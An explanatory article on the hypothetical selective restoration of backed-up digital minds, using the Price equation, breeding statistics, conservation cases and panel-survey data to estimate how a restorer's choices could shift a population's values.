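# Selective restoration of backed-up minds and its effect on a population's values

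## What is selective restoration of backed-up minds?

Selective restoration means choosing which stored minds to restart, how many copies of each to run, and which saved state to start each one from. It is hypothetical, since nobody has yet stored a human mind. The idea is part of a wider literature on digital minds, which are minds that run as software. A digital mind could be an emulation, made by scanning a particular human brain and reproducing its workings in a computer, or an AI system with its own views and aims. Either kind exists as data that a machine keeps updating, so anyone who controls the machine can save and copy the data and restart the mind elsewhere.

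A snapshot is the complete saved state of a digital mind at one moment, and restoration means starting the mind again from a snapshot. If the original is still running, restoration produces a second copy that starts with the same memories and character and then lives a separate life. A lineage is all the running copies that descend from one original mind.

### A digital city and its archive

Imagine a virtual city of one million emulations who work for wages and elect a council, with one vote each. Once a year, every resident stores a snapshot of their mind in an archive far from the data centres that run the city. An earthquake destroys the data centres, and every running mind stops. The archive survives, with ten yearly snapshots of each resident.

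Factories outside the city can supply enough hardware in the first year for 100,000 minds, a tenth of the old population, and full recovery will take a decade or more. Someone, called the restorer, has to decide the order in which minds are restored. The restorer might be an emergency committee, the company that owns the vault, or an AI system that the council left in charge.

The restorer has to decide whom to revive. A sensible committee might begin with people who can repair power lines and make chips. Suppose that before the earthquake, 60 percent of residents put personal freedom first when it clashed with common security and 40 percent put security first, but 55 percent of people in the repair trades put security first. If the committee fills all 100,000 places with a representative sample of people from those trades, most of the first restored electorate will put security first, even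 if the committee never asked any residents about their politics.

The committee also has to decide how many copies of each mind to run. One outstanding chip designer may be worth more to the recovery than fifty average ones, so the committee might start fifty copies of her. If every running mind has a vote, her copies begin with fifty votes. They will become less alike as their experiences differ, but they would probably vote similarly in an election held the following week.

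The committee also has to choose which of the designer's snapshots to restore. The latest is the obvious default, but the committee might prefer one from six years earlier, when she still worked daily with an older process that the surviving factories can run. The designer in that earlier snapshot may have cared about different things.

### Selection and editing

Selection leaves every snapshot as it was, unlike editing, which alters a mind's stored data, for instance so that a resident wakes with a loyalty she never had. Each resident who wakes in the half-rebuilt city is an authentic earlier person, with her own memories and reasons for her views. Selection still changes the population. In the example, the share who put security first rose from 40 to 55 percent.

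This makes selection hard to notice from the inside. An engineer could detect editing with a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes when any part of the file changes, but every mind in a selectively restored city would pass that test. A resident who wondered whether anyone had tampered with her convictions would correctly conclude that nobody had. Selection changes which minds are running, so an auditor would have to compare the list of running minds with the archive and know something about what the people still in storage value.

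The choice of date somewhat blurs the line between restoring a mind and editing it. Reviving the designer from a six-year-old snapshot removes everything she has learned or come to believe since then, and her later self might well call that an edit. But selective restoration limits the restorer to the ten states in the archive, all of which the designer really passed through.

### What counts as a value

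In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on copied minds, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) used "values" to mean preferences, desires and moral convictions of every kind. A narrower sense suits questions about a population's politics, in which values are the lasting priorities that guide a person's choices and votes. These include putting freedom before security, but not a passing wish for a larger virtual flat.

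Factual beliefs are separate from values. A resident restored from an old snapshot may believe that a bridge still stands or that an old rival still sits on the council, and news can correct her without changing her priorities. Conventions are different from both. Residents who count the hours from noon do so because everyone else does, and most would readily switch if the others did.

Votes depend on both people's values and their factual beliefs. A resident may vote for a curfew because she ranks order above liberty, or because she wrongly believes that looters are in the streets. A different election result after a restoration is therefore weak evidence by itself that the city's values have changed.

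### What exists today

Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Researchers have built working models of smaller nervous systems, but whether any of these counts as an emulation depends on the definition. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it only matches the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was absent. An archive of simulations would be a poor basis for rebuilding a city, because the restored residents might behave differently from the originals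 in new circumstances.

Present techniques are very far from producing a human emulation. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a small worm and for the fruit fly. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report a mapped sample of about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 identified cells. An emulation would also require a record of how the neurons behave, and no team had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. Mapping at this resolution works only on dead, sliced tissue, so taking a person's first snapshot with current methods would destroy the original brain.

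Storage looks like a smaller obstacle. Raw images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), but a finished model could be far smaller. In one example, Hanson assumed for illustration that a running mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. At that size, the imagined city's whole archive, with ten snapshots for each of a million residents, would take up about 1.25 zettabytes, less than the raw images of one brain. But nobody knows how much detail a faithful model would need.

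In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and eats, partly controlled by a model of about 140,000 neurons. Media reports followed that someone had "uploaded" an insect. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing, and explains that the team set the links between brain and body by hand. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model acted as little more than a switch. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation also asked whether the model carried the memories of an individual fly, and argued that without them the result is "a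 generic model, not an upload."

For *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained the layers in between until the body walked. So lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works as the animal's brain does. One of the paper's reviewers asked for an obvious control, scrambling the wiring to see whether anything changed.

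A later fly study, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), included that control. The team built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of one adult female's brain and nerve cord, without training it. In a simulated body, the network reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources hidden behind obstacles. When the team shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of links, the network reached 18 percent. A rule that weakened certain synapses turned attraction to an odour into avoidance, although the learning became specific to that odour only after the team scaled down one class of connections.

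That is good evidence that the measured wiring matters, but only seven of 15 nerve pathways with a known function passed the tests that the team had written down beforehand. The signal for an escape jump didn't reach the muscle neuron until the researchers added an electrical link by hand, because the connectome records only chemical synapses. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) lists other things that a wiring map omits, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse, and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". For restoration the individual matters most, but Minnick and colleagues compared their network with the known behaviour of flies in general. Nobody has shown that a model retains what the fly it was built from had learned.

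Projects on humans are even further from backing up a mind, despite names like "digital twin". According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford institute announced in November that it would train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Its scanning methods do not resolve single neurons. If the project succeeded, it would produce a model that predicts brain activity, not a backup of any participant's mind.

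AI systems are much closer to what the story describes. A company keeps a trained model as a file of numbers, called weights. It can load the same file onto many servers at once and restart a retired version for as long as it keeps the file. For an AI agent in the middle of a task, a full snapshot would also include its working record of instructions, notes and results. Companies therefore store, copy and restart models routinely, and successive versions of a model can differ in the values they express. Researchers and companies disagree about whether any current system has lasting aims of its own, and about whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. These questions bear on whether leaving a system in storage wrongs it, but much less on the political effect of restoration, because a system that votes or makes decisions changes the outcome whether or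 not it feels anything.

### Where the idea comes from

Most parts of the idea come from four works, none of which is mainly about restoration after a catastrophe. In the 1994 essay, Hanson described "uploads", his word for emulations, who save backups and have the latest one installed in a new body after an accident. He treated this as a private form of life insurance and thought copying would have larger consequences. An upload who would find life worth living at a low wage would agree to be copied as long as wages stayed above that level. Copies would then multiply and push wages down until most workers in a trade descended from the few people willing to work for the lowest wages. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, and the population would then share the values of those few.

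Hanson allowed that investors might speed this up by tampering with minds, but his argument requires only unequal copying. In his essay, thousands of lenders and employers do the selecting through the market, each looking for a return, whereas in the digital city a restorer could make the whole selection with one list.

Carl Shulman came closest to discussing the catastrophe itself in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He observed that copies made from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. In a passing example, such a group wins a war but loses 90 percent of its members to retaliation, then replaces them as new hardware becomes available. Shulman did not ask in what proportions the dead should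 return. That question arises in a city whose residents disagree, but hardly arises in his example, because members with the same aims are nearly interchangeable.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the early essay into a book about an economy of emulations, or "ems". His "clan" is the set of all copies of one original human, called a lineage here. He expected the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He also expected ems to be able to afford an archive copy for every five minutes of experience, which would give a restorer far more than ten dates to choose from. He thought one vote per em would work badly because ems can be copied, and that it would be feasible to weight votes by the speed at which each mind runs.

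Holden Karnofsky brought the subject to a wider audience in 2021 with *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. His "digital people" are conscious, have human rights and can be copied at will. Karnofsky called escape from death through backups "small potatoes" compared with the effects on economic growth, social science and political stability. He also mentioned in passing that whoever runs a virtual community might reset it to an earlier state.

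## How far can the restorer's choices shift a population's values?

None of these works calculates how far a restorer could move a population's values, but evolutionary biologists have a method for this kind of calculation. Average antler size in a deer population can change between generations because some parents leave many offspring while others leave none, and because offspring can differ from their parents. Both can happen at once. Likewise, average values in a restored city can change because some archived minds run in many copies while others stay in storage, and because a copy may start from an old snapshot whose values differ from those in the latest one.

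George Price found an equation that separates the two causes. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, used it for genes but noted that it also works elsewhere, giving the example of a course of study. If a student's chance of passing depends on IQ, and the course leaves IQ unchanged, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. Researchers have since used it for changes in language, as in *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*. Nobody seems to have applied it to stored minds, but its derivation involves only averages and assumes nothing about genes, so it applies to them too.

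### The Price equation

Each archived mind has a number, z, that represents the value in question in its latest snapshot. On a yes-or-no issue, z is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent, so the average of z is the supporters' share of the archive. The number of copies of each mind that the restorer runs is w, which is 0 for a mind that stays in storage. Price (1995) used the same method for apples in *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published after his death. He counted an unpicked apple as an "empty package", which allowed him to treat picking fruit and breeding animals as one process.

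Write E( ) for the average over every archived mind, including those still in storage. The old average value is E(z). After restoration each mind counts w times, and its copies have the value z plus any change that comes from using an older snapshot. The new average is the total value of the running copies divided by their number. Dividing both totals by the size of the archive leaves the ratio as it was, so:

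new average = E(w × z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

The covariance of w and z measures whether minds with a high z tend to get more copies. By definition:

Cov(w,z) = E(w × z) − mean w × mean z

It follows that E(w × z) / mean w equals the old average plus Cov(w,z) / mean w. Substituting this and subtracting the old average gives the Price equation:

change in average value = Cov(w,z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

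The covariance term measures the effect of choosing whom to revive and how many copies to run. The snapshot term measures the effect of choosing the snapshot's date. The snapshot term multiplies each change by w, so an old snapshot has no effect unless someone runs it, and running three copies has three times the effect of running one.

Some theorists consider the Price equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. One group of critics compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that it predicts nothing by itself but defends it as a general definition of selection. The objection matters less for restoration than for deer, because a biologist has to discover why some deer leave more offspring, while a restorer decides how many copies of each mind to make. To calculate the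 shift in values, anyone with the restorer's list needs to find out only what the archived minds value.

### An example with 1,000 minds

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 minds, of whom 400 support a policy and 600 oppose it. The restorer revives 320 supporters and 180 opponents, then runs three copies of each revived supporter and one of each revived opponent. Finally, for 60 of the revived opponents, the restorer replaces the latest snapshot with an older one from when they supported the policy.

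| Restorer's choice | Running supporters | Running opponents | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one copy each | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Only 320 supporters and 180 opponents | 320 | 180 | 64% |
| Three copies of each revived supporter | 960 | 180 | 84% |
| Older snapshots for 60 opponents | 1,020 | 120 | 89% |

The equation gives the same answer. The restorer runs 1,140 copies from 1,000 archived minds, so mean w is 1.14. Supporters in the latest snapshots account for 960 copies, so E(w × z) is 0.96. The covariance is therefore 0.96 − 1.14 × 0.40 = 0.504, and dividing by 1.14 gives 0.442. The 60 older snapshots each run once and raise z from 0 to 1, so the snapshot term is 0.06 / 1.14 = 0.053. The new share is 0.40 + 0.442 + 0.053, or about 89 percent.

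If the restorer also ran three copies of each of those 60 minds, support would rise only to 90 percent, but the snapshot term would grow from 5 points to 14. The split between the two terms is also partly a convention. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes a version, favoured by the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which the snapshot term is a plain average that ignores copy numbers. Under that version, the choice of snapshot accounts for 6.0 points instead of 5.3 for the 1,000 minds in the table, and the other choices account for correspondingly less. An auditor can therefore state the total shift exactly but should treat the split as approximate.

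### What limits the shift

On a yes-or-no issue, the new ratio of supporters to opponents is the old ratio multiplied by the restorer's favouritism, meaning the average number of copies per archived supporter divided by the average number per archived opponent. Before the restorer turns to older snapshots, archived supporters average 2.4 copies (960 / 400) and opponents 0.3 (180 / 600). That is eightfold favouritism, and it turns a ratio of 400 to 600 into one of 960 to 180, or 84 percent supporters. A promise to revive everybody would not by itself prevent a large shift, because the restorer could get the same 84 percent by running eight copies of each supporter and one of each opponent.

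The same favouritism has very different effects on different issues. Eightfold favouritism would lift a view held by 1 percent of the archive only to about 7.5 percent. Gardner's general explanation is that the covariance term equals the variance in z multiplied by the slope of a line relating copy numbers to z. The variance shrinks as people come closer to agreement, and is zero when everyone agrees. Selection therefore moves a population most easily on questions that already divide it.

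In principle, a restorer with enough hardware can make the share of the population holding a given view anything from 0 to 100 percent, as long as the archive holds at least one mind on each side of the question. But selection cannot move an average past the most extreme snapshot in the archive. If the archived minds' concern for security ranges from 10 to 90 on some scale, no selection of copies will average 95. Animal breeders can pass such limits over many generations because mating combines genes in new ways. Copying does not combine minds, so the restorer can choose only among outlooks that somebody already had. Moving the average further would require the minds to be edited or to change after they wake.

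### Selecting for something else

The equation contains nothing about motives. Price wanted a definition of selection that left out preferences and decisions, so he counted any process as selection if the amount of each thing that came through was non-randomly related to the property being studied. In his example, a prospector collects rocks with visible gold in a region where gold and silver occur together. The silver content of the collection rises too, although the prospector can't see the silver. In the same way, a committee that revives people by skill, wealth or obedience changes every value that correlates with those traits.

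Plant and animal breeders have a formula for the size of this side effect, and *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* sets out its parts:

change in average value = selection intensity × correlation × standard deviation

Selection intensity is the difference between the average skill of the chosen group and that of everyone, measured in standard deviations. If skill follows a bell curve and the restorer takes everyone above a cut-off, the intensity depends only on the fraction chosen. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* gives an intensity of 1.76 for the best tenth and 2.06 for the best twentieth. Under these assumptions, the product of the intensity, the correlation between skill and the value, and the value's standard deviation is the Price equation's covariance term.

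In the digital city, the first year's hardware can run a tenth of the old population. Suppose the committee fills it with the most skilled tenth. Each resident has a score for how strongly they put security before freedom, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Residents who score above 50 vote for security. If skill has a modest correlation of 0.3 with the score, the average rises by 1.76 × 0.3 × 15, or 7.9 points. A city that was evenly split then has a 71 percent majority for security.

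| Correlation between skill and security score | Rise in average score | Share voting for security (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 84% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between skill and political preference, which residents would hardly notice in daily life, is enough to decide an election in an evenly divided city. Restoring the people on the same list also shifts the population's attitudes to risk, religion or equality, each by an amount that depends on its correlation with skill.

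If each resident runs only once, the side effect shrinks as more hardware becomes available. The intensity falls to 0.80 when the committee restores the more skilled half of the archive, and to zero when it restores everyone. The effect need not shrink if the committee can make copies. It could fill the same 100,000 places with a hundred copies each of the thousand most skilled residents. The intensity would then be 3.37, the average score would rise by 15 points, and security would win about 85 percent of the vote.

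The formula also applies to a restorer who wants to select by values but has to guess them, for example from old messages or a personality test. The correlation then measures how accurate the guesses are. The effect is proportional to this accuracy, so a poor test weakens the effect but does not remove it, and very strict selection can make up for much of the inaccuracy.

Selection by wealth or obedience would work the same way. A restorer who revives residents in the order their estates can pay moves the city towards the values of the rich. One who looks for a record of following orders will probably get an electorate that defers to authority, perhaps including the restorer's own. Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. He also expected selection to affect attitudes to death. Making a copy might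 sometimes offer a small chance of a large profit, but the copy would more probably run out of money and lose its brain and body. Many people might decline such a gamble because they dislike the prospect of that death. Others might think it not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and Hanson expected evolution to favour their values.

No one has measured how skill or obedience correlates with values among emulations, so the percentages in the table only illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. The correlations could be negative, or cancel out across trades, but a restorer has no reason to expect them all to be zero.

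### Chance in small groups

A restorer who distrusts all criteria might draw lots. Price did not count a random draw as selection. On average, a lottery leaves each value's share of the population unchanged, but any one draw can shift the shares, and small draws often shift them a lot. When a few individuals start a new population and happen to be unrepresentative of the old one, biologists call the lasting difference the founder effect.

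The typical error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share in a large archive and n is the number of minds in the draw. If 40 percent of residents put security first and emergency power can run only 20 minds, the typical error is 11 percentage points. In about one draw in eight, most of the 20 would put security first, although most of the city did not. With 2,000 minds the typical error falls to about one point, and with 100,000 it is negligible.

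Making copies afterwards doesn't reduce the sampling error, which depends on the number of separate lineages. If the committee draws 20 minds and runs 5,000 copies of each, the city has 100,000 residents but still has the error of a sample of 20.

Rare views are the most likely to be lost. If 1 percent of residents hold a view, it will be missing from 82 percent of random draws of 20 minds, 37 percent of draws of 100, and less than 1 percent of draws of 500.

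In captive animals, the effects of a small founding population can last for generations. The captive flock of whooping cranes began with 35 birds, and *Persistent Genomic Erosion in Whooping Cranes Despite Demographic Recovery* reports that it kept losing genetic variety for generations, even though its managers used detailed family records to avoid pairing close relatives. Starting new groups from small samples of an existing one adds to the damage. Cuvier's gazelles in captivity descend from one male and three females. Keepers in Almería, Spain, sent eight animals to Munich in 1980, and sixteen animals from Munich later started the North American herd in San Diego. Moreno, Cervantes and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the pedigree to identify undesirable losses of genetic diversity*, found that the average inbreeding coefficient, which is the chance that an animal inherited two identical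 copies of a gene from one ancestor, was 0.45 in North America and 0.26 in Almería. A restorer who populated a second city with a sample of people from the first would likewise add a second sampling error to the original one.

The comparison is imperfect because a mind not chosen in the lottery is still in the archive and can join a later draw, while a gene variant that no living crane carries is usually gone.

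### Counting lineages

A head count hides how few minds a population may come from. Breeders have a measure that corrects for this, the effective number of founders. According to *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse*, it is the number of equally contributing founders that would be expected to produce the diversity actually present. For restored minds the equivalent is the effective number of lineages:

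effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all lineages)

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two running copies, picked at random with replacement, belong to the same lineage, and its inverse is the effective number of lineages. If ten lineages each make up a tenth of the population, the effective number is ten, and any inequality between them lowers it. In *Studbook and molecular analyses for the endangered black-lion-tamarin*, for example, the 35 registered founders of a captive monkey population have an effective number of only ten. If one chip designer had 50,000 copies in a city of 100,000 and every other resident had one, the city would contain 50,001 lineages but an effective number of about four.

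The effective number measures diversity and is a poor detector of political bias. In the example with 1,000 minds, it falls from 1,000 to about 425 while support for the policy more than doubles. A restorer could also reduce diversity without changing support. Restoring two supporters and three opponents, with 200 copies each, would keep support at exactly 40 percent but lower the effective number to five. An auditor would have to report both the effective number and the level of support. Even then the picture would be incomplete, because two lineages may think alike on everything, and copies within one lineage may come to disagree.

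### How conservation breeders handle the problem

Managers of endangered species make a similar choice every year when they decide which animals breed. Their standard method uses mean kinship, the average relatedness of an animal to the rest of its population. Managers first breed the animals with low mean kinship, which come from rare lines rather than over-represented families. This evens out the founders' contributions over time. Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy proposed the method in 1994, and according to *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*, zoos throughout the world have adopted it.

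Minimising mean kinship also protects against unintended selection. *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations* compares this method with random mating and with selection for a particular behaviour. Minimising kinship led to the least inbreeding of the three and slowed the animals' adaptation to captivity. Choosing breeders by a single useful trait tends to favour the few families that have it, and choosing which minds to restore by their repair skills might likewise favour a few lineages.

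The recovery of the black-footed ferret is the closest case to restoration from an archive. Biologists thought this North American predator was extinct until a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981. Disease reduced the population to 18 animals, which were all taken into captivity. *Reproductive endocrinology of endangered black-footed ferrets* records that only seven of them became founders of the breeding programme. More than 11,000 kits have descended from those seven, according to vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving conservation*, but population growth could not restore genetic variety that the founders lacked.

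A female black-footed ferret named Willa died in 1988 with no living descendants, but the San Diego Zoo had frozen some of her tissue. When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) announced two new clones, it reported that the samples held three times as much unique genetic variation as the average living ferret. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 but could not breed. Antonia, one of the later two, raised two kits in 2024. *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue*, a page by Revive & Restore, a conservation group that helped run the project, reports twelve more births in summer 2025 and counts Willa as the population's eighth founder.

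Conservation managers chose to clone the ferret Willa because living ferrets lacked her genes. Cloning programmes for ferrets and Przewalski's horses both follow this principle, which *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* describes as reviving historic individuals whose genetic variation is scarce or absent today. A restorer with the same aim would search the archive for people whose outlook was missing from the running city and wake them next.

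But diversity and fair representation are different aims. Breeders try to give every founder an equal contribution, and nobody minds if a rare gene becomes more common than it was in the wild, but a city's residents might well object if a minority opinion became more common this way. If the restorer balanced opinions, the 400 supporters and 600 opponents in the archive would become two equal groups, and support would rise from 40 to 50 percent without anyone changing their mind. Balancing lineages, by restoring one copy of every archived mind, would keep support at 40 percent.

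### Which population is the baseline?

A shift has to be measured from a starting population, and the Price equation works with any. After a catastrophe, the candidates include the population just before it, the survivors and the archive. In the digital city, nobody survived and every resident had a yearly backup, so the archive matched the city's population. Real archives would probably be less complete. Hanson expected backups to offer near immortality to "those who could afford it", and thought many of the first uploads might be people whom cryonics companies had frozen after death, since permission to experiment on their brains might be easier to get. Neither group would be a random sample of humanity.

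Suppose a city has 400 supporters of a policy and 600 opponents, backups are expensive, and supporters are richer. If 320 supporters and 180 opponents pay for backups, the archive holds 500 minds, 64 percent of whom support the policy. A scrupulous restorer who then revives everyone in the archive once will preserve that percentage, but support will be 24 points higher than in the old city. The rise is the same as in the worked example, where the restorer chose the same 500 minds on purpose.

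If the restorer also runs three copies of each supporter, support reaches 84 percent. Of the total 44-point change, 24 points come from the price of backups and 20 from the restorer. The archive is therefore the right baseline for judging the restorer's own influence, and the old population for judging how far the city has moved. A restorer who reports only the 20-point change from the archive can be honest and still leave out more than half of the total change.

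Survivors complicate matters because they are the only people present to object. Suppose 100 residents had been running on a separate machine when the disaster struck, and 70 of them support the policy. A restoration that brings back 64 percent supporters is a small loss for the policy compared with this group, but a large gain compared with the old city. The survivors have an obvious interest in using themselves as the baseline, since they hold all the votes until others wake.

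In 2009, conservation biologists took eleven frogs from the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where an epidemic was destroying the species, to found a captive colony. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* compares the founders' genetic diversity with that of 100,000 random groups of eleven, drawn by computer from 74 frogs sampled before the epidemic. The founders' diversity fell well within the range of the random groups. The same test would suit a restored city if records of the old population survived. However, the test has little power with groups this small, because random groups of eleven differ so much that only an extreme imbalance would stand out.

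Restorers sometimes deliberately give up the old baseline. Sailors and settlers had wiped out the giant tortoises of Floreana, in the Galápagos, by about 1840, but hybrids with some Floreana ancestry survived on another island. Breeding the hybrids back towards the original would have taken too long because tortoise generations are long. As vonHoldt and colleagues recount, the managers aimed for high genetic diversity instead, and in February 2026 they released more than 150 mixed tortoises to fill the lost species' role on the island. A committee that needs electricity within weeks could make a similar case for an unrepresentative first wave of engineers, but the engineers, unlike the tortoises, could then vote on whom to restore next.

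Even with complete records of the old city, someone would have to decide whether to count lineages or individual copies. Suppose the chip designer already had fifty copies at work before the earthquake, each with a vote. Restoring one copy per lineage would reduce her fifty votes to one, which a committee could defend as equal treatment of persons. The other forty-nine copies, each with a separate life and their own snapshot, could reply that the committee had left them in storage while it revived their neighbours.

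## How much does the choice of snapshot matter?

The size of the Price equation's snapshot term depends on how much people's values change between two dates. Nobody can compare two snapshots of a human mind yet, but sociologists do something similar with panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions every year or two.

### Do adults change their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two models of adult attitudes. In the active updating model, an experience changes a person's view, and the change lasts until something else changes it again. In the settled dispositions model, people form a baseline early in life, and later events shift them away from it only temporarily.

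Answers vary from one interview to the next under both models, so Kiley and Vaisey checked whether the changes lasted. They used US General Social Survey data from several groups of adults, each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If their views are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

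One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only been wavering around a settled view, about half would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey concluded that less than 1 percent of the sample showed lasting change. Their count is probably a little low, because some of the expected half may also have changed for good. If everyone with a lasting change repeated the new answer and the others split evenly, the number would be 37 people, or 1.6 percent.

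Kiley and Vaisey applied the method to 183 attitudes and habits and found no sign of lasting change in 75 of them. They estimated that fewer than 1 percent of people changed lastingly on most items, and no more than 5 percent on any item.

Surveys that run longer than four years find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels and found strong evidence that adults change persistently over their lives. But the changes were small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that they averaged about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

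Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much change matters, using 609 items from seven panels in five countries. They set aside temporary swings and survey errors, and divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and change within people during the survey. Change accounted for a median of 9.4 percent of this variation, and no more than 26 percent for any item. Views on gender roles and civil liberties changed least, while confidence in particular leaders and satisfaction with life changed most.

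*The malleability of cultural values* rejects the settled view and argues that values can change substantially within a lifetime. Small changes can also add up over decades. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, describes a large study in which personal values shifted in predictable ways with age. A snapshot from forty years ago could therefore differ noticeably from the latest one, even if one from four years ago would not.

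For the digital city, the survey figures imply that the choice of snapshot date has a small effect when everyone gets the same date, far smaller than the effect of choosing which people to restore. Residents' scores for putting security before freedom had a standard deviation of 15, so 0.07 standard deviations is about one point. The average score would move by that much if the restorer used a ten-year-old snapshot of every resident, and residents had changed as slowly as the people in these surveys. An evenly divided city would then vote 53 to 47. By comparison, filling the first places with the most skilled tenth moved the average by 7.9 points, under a modest correlation between skill and politics.

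### How societies change when adults mostly don't

Public opinion can change substantially even if few adults change their minds, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. In one example from The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, each birth cohort's views were almost identical to its views 47 years earlier. Opinion changed only because people born before 1928 fell from 49 percent of respondents to none, while millennials rose to 36 percent. This turnover had a larger effect than people changing their minds on six of the eight American questions the newspaper examined, and on average its effect was about twice as large.

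The balance between turnover and changed minds differs between issues. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk, 2026) examines American support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 36.7 percent in the early 1970s to 16.4 percent in the early 1990s. Turnover accounts for about 11 of those 20 points and changed minds for about 9. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compares 56 survey items in eight countries and reports that turnover seems to matter more on sensitive subjects. People may have fewer chances to persuade each other about things they avoid discussing.

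Researchers disagree about why support for legalising marijuana has grown recently. Kiley and Vaisey attributed the growth mainly to turnover, whereas The Economist found that changed minds mattered more. Method is probably part of the reason, because Kiley and Vaisey's test cannot detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction. Support rose from about 35 percent in 2006 to nearly 60 percent in less than ten years, which is very fast for turnover alone. The evidence for changed minds is clearer on gay rights, where all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions showed lasting changes. Leading politicians were changing their positions on gay rights in the same years.

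A restorer who picks one past date for the whole archive would undo residents' changes of mind since then, which are few on most issues. But residents who arrived after that date would be missing, because they have no snapshot from it, and people who had since left might return. In a city with many arrivals and departures, an old date could shift values mainly by changing who is there.

### Whose snapshot date matters most

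Restoring everyone from the same date also lets opposite changes cancel out. Suppose that every two years 2 percent of residents change sides on some issue, half in each direction, and that nobody changes twice. After ten years, 10 percent have changed sides. Restoring everyone from ten-year-old snapshots would not change either side's share of the vote. If the restorer used old snapshots only for people who had left the restorer's side, that side would gain 5 percentage points.

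The restorer would first have to find those people, which is hard with survey answers alone. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) simulated surveys in which they knew who had really changed. From the answers, they could typically identify 36 to 61 percent of the changers, depending on the issue. They also ran a million simulations of the shift in opinion on marijuana and kept the 911 that best matched the real data. In some of these, many people shifted slightly, while in others a few people shifted a lot.

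A restorer could tolerate many mistakes, because an old snapshot of someone who has not changed still holds the same values. A restorer willing to test copies could also get better evidence by waking one from each date and asking it how it would vote. Shulman pointed out that copies of a saved emulation could go through "exhaustive psychological testing" and staged situations until their loyalties were clear.

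Testing copies would also reveal temporary moods. In most of the items that Edelmann and colleagues studied, passing fluctuation and survey error made up between 22 and 37 percent of all variation. Suppose that 30 percent of the variation in the security score is real fluctuation, independent from year to year. If the restorer chose the highest-scoring of each resident's ten yearly snapshots, their average score would be about 13 points higher on the day they woke. That is an upper limit, since some of the fluctuation in surveys is error. Residents would drift back towards their usual views, but an election in the first few weeks might take place before they did, and its winners could make decisions that outlast the mood.

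The snapshot's date matters more for young people, whose views have had less time to settle. Kiley and Vaisey found a fairly consistent age difference on 22 survey items, and younger respondents made more lasting changes on 14 of them. On trust in other people and on being liberal or conservative, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. But older people changed more on whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because few people think about this when they are young.

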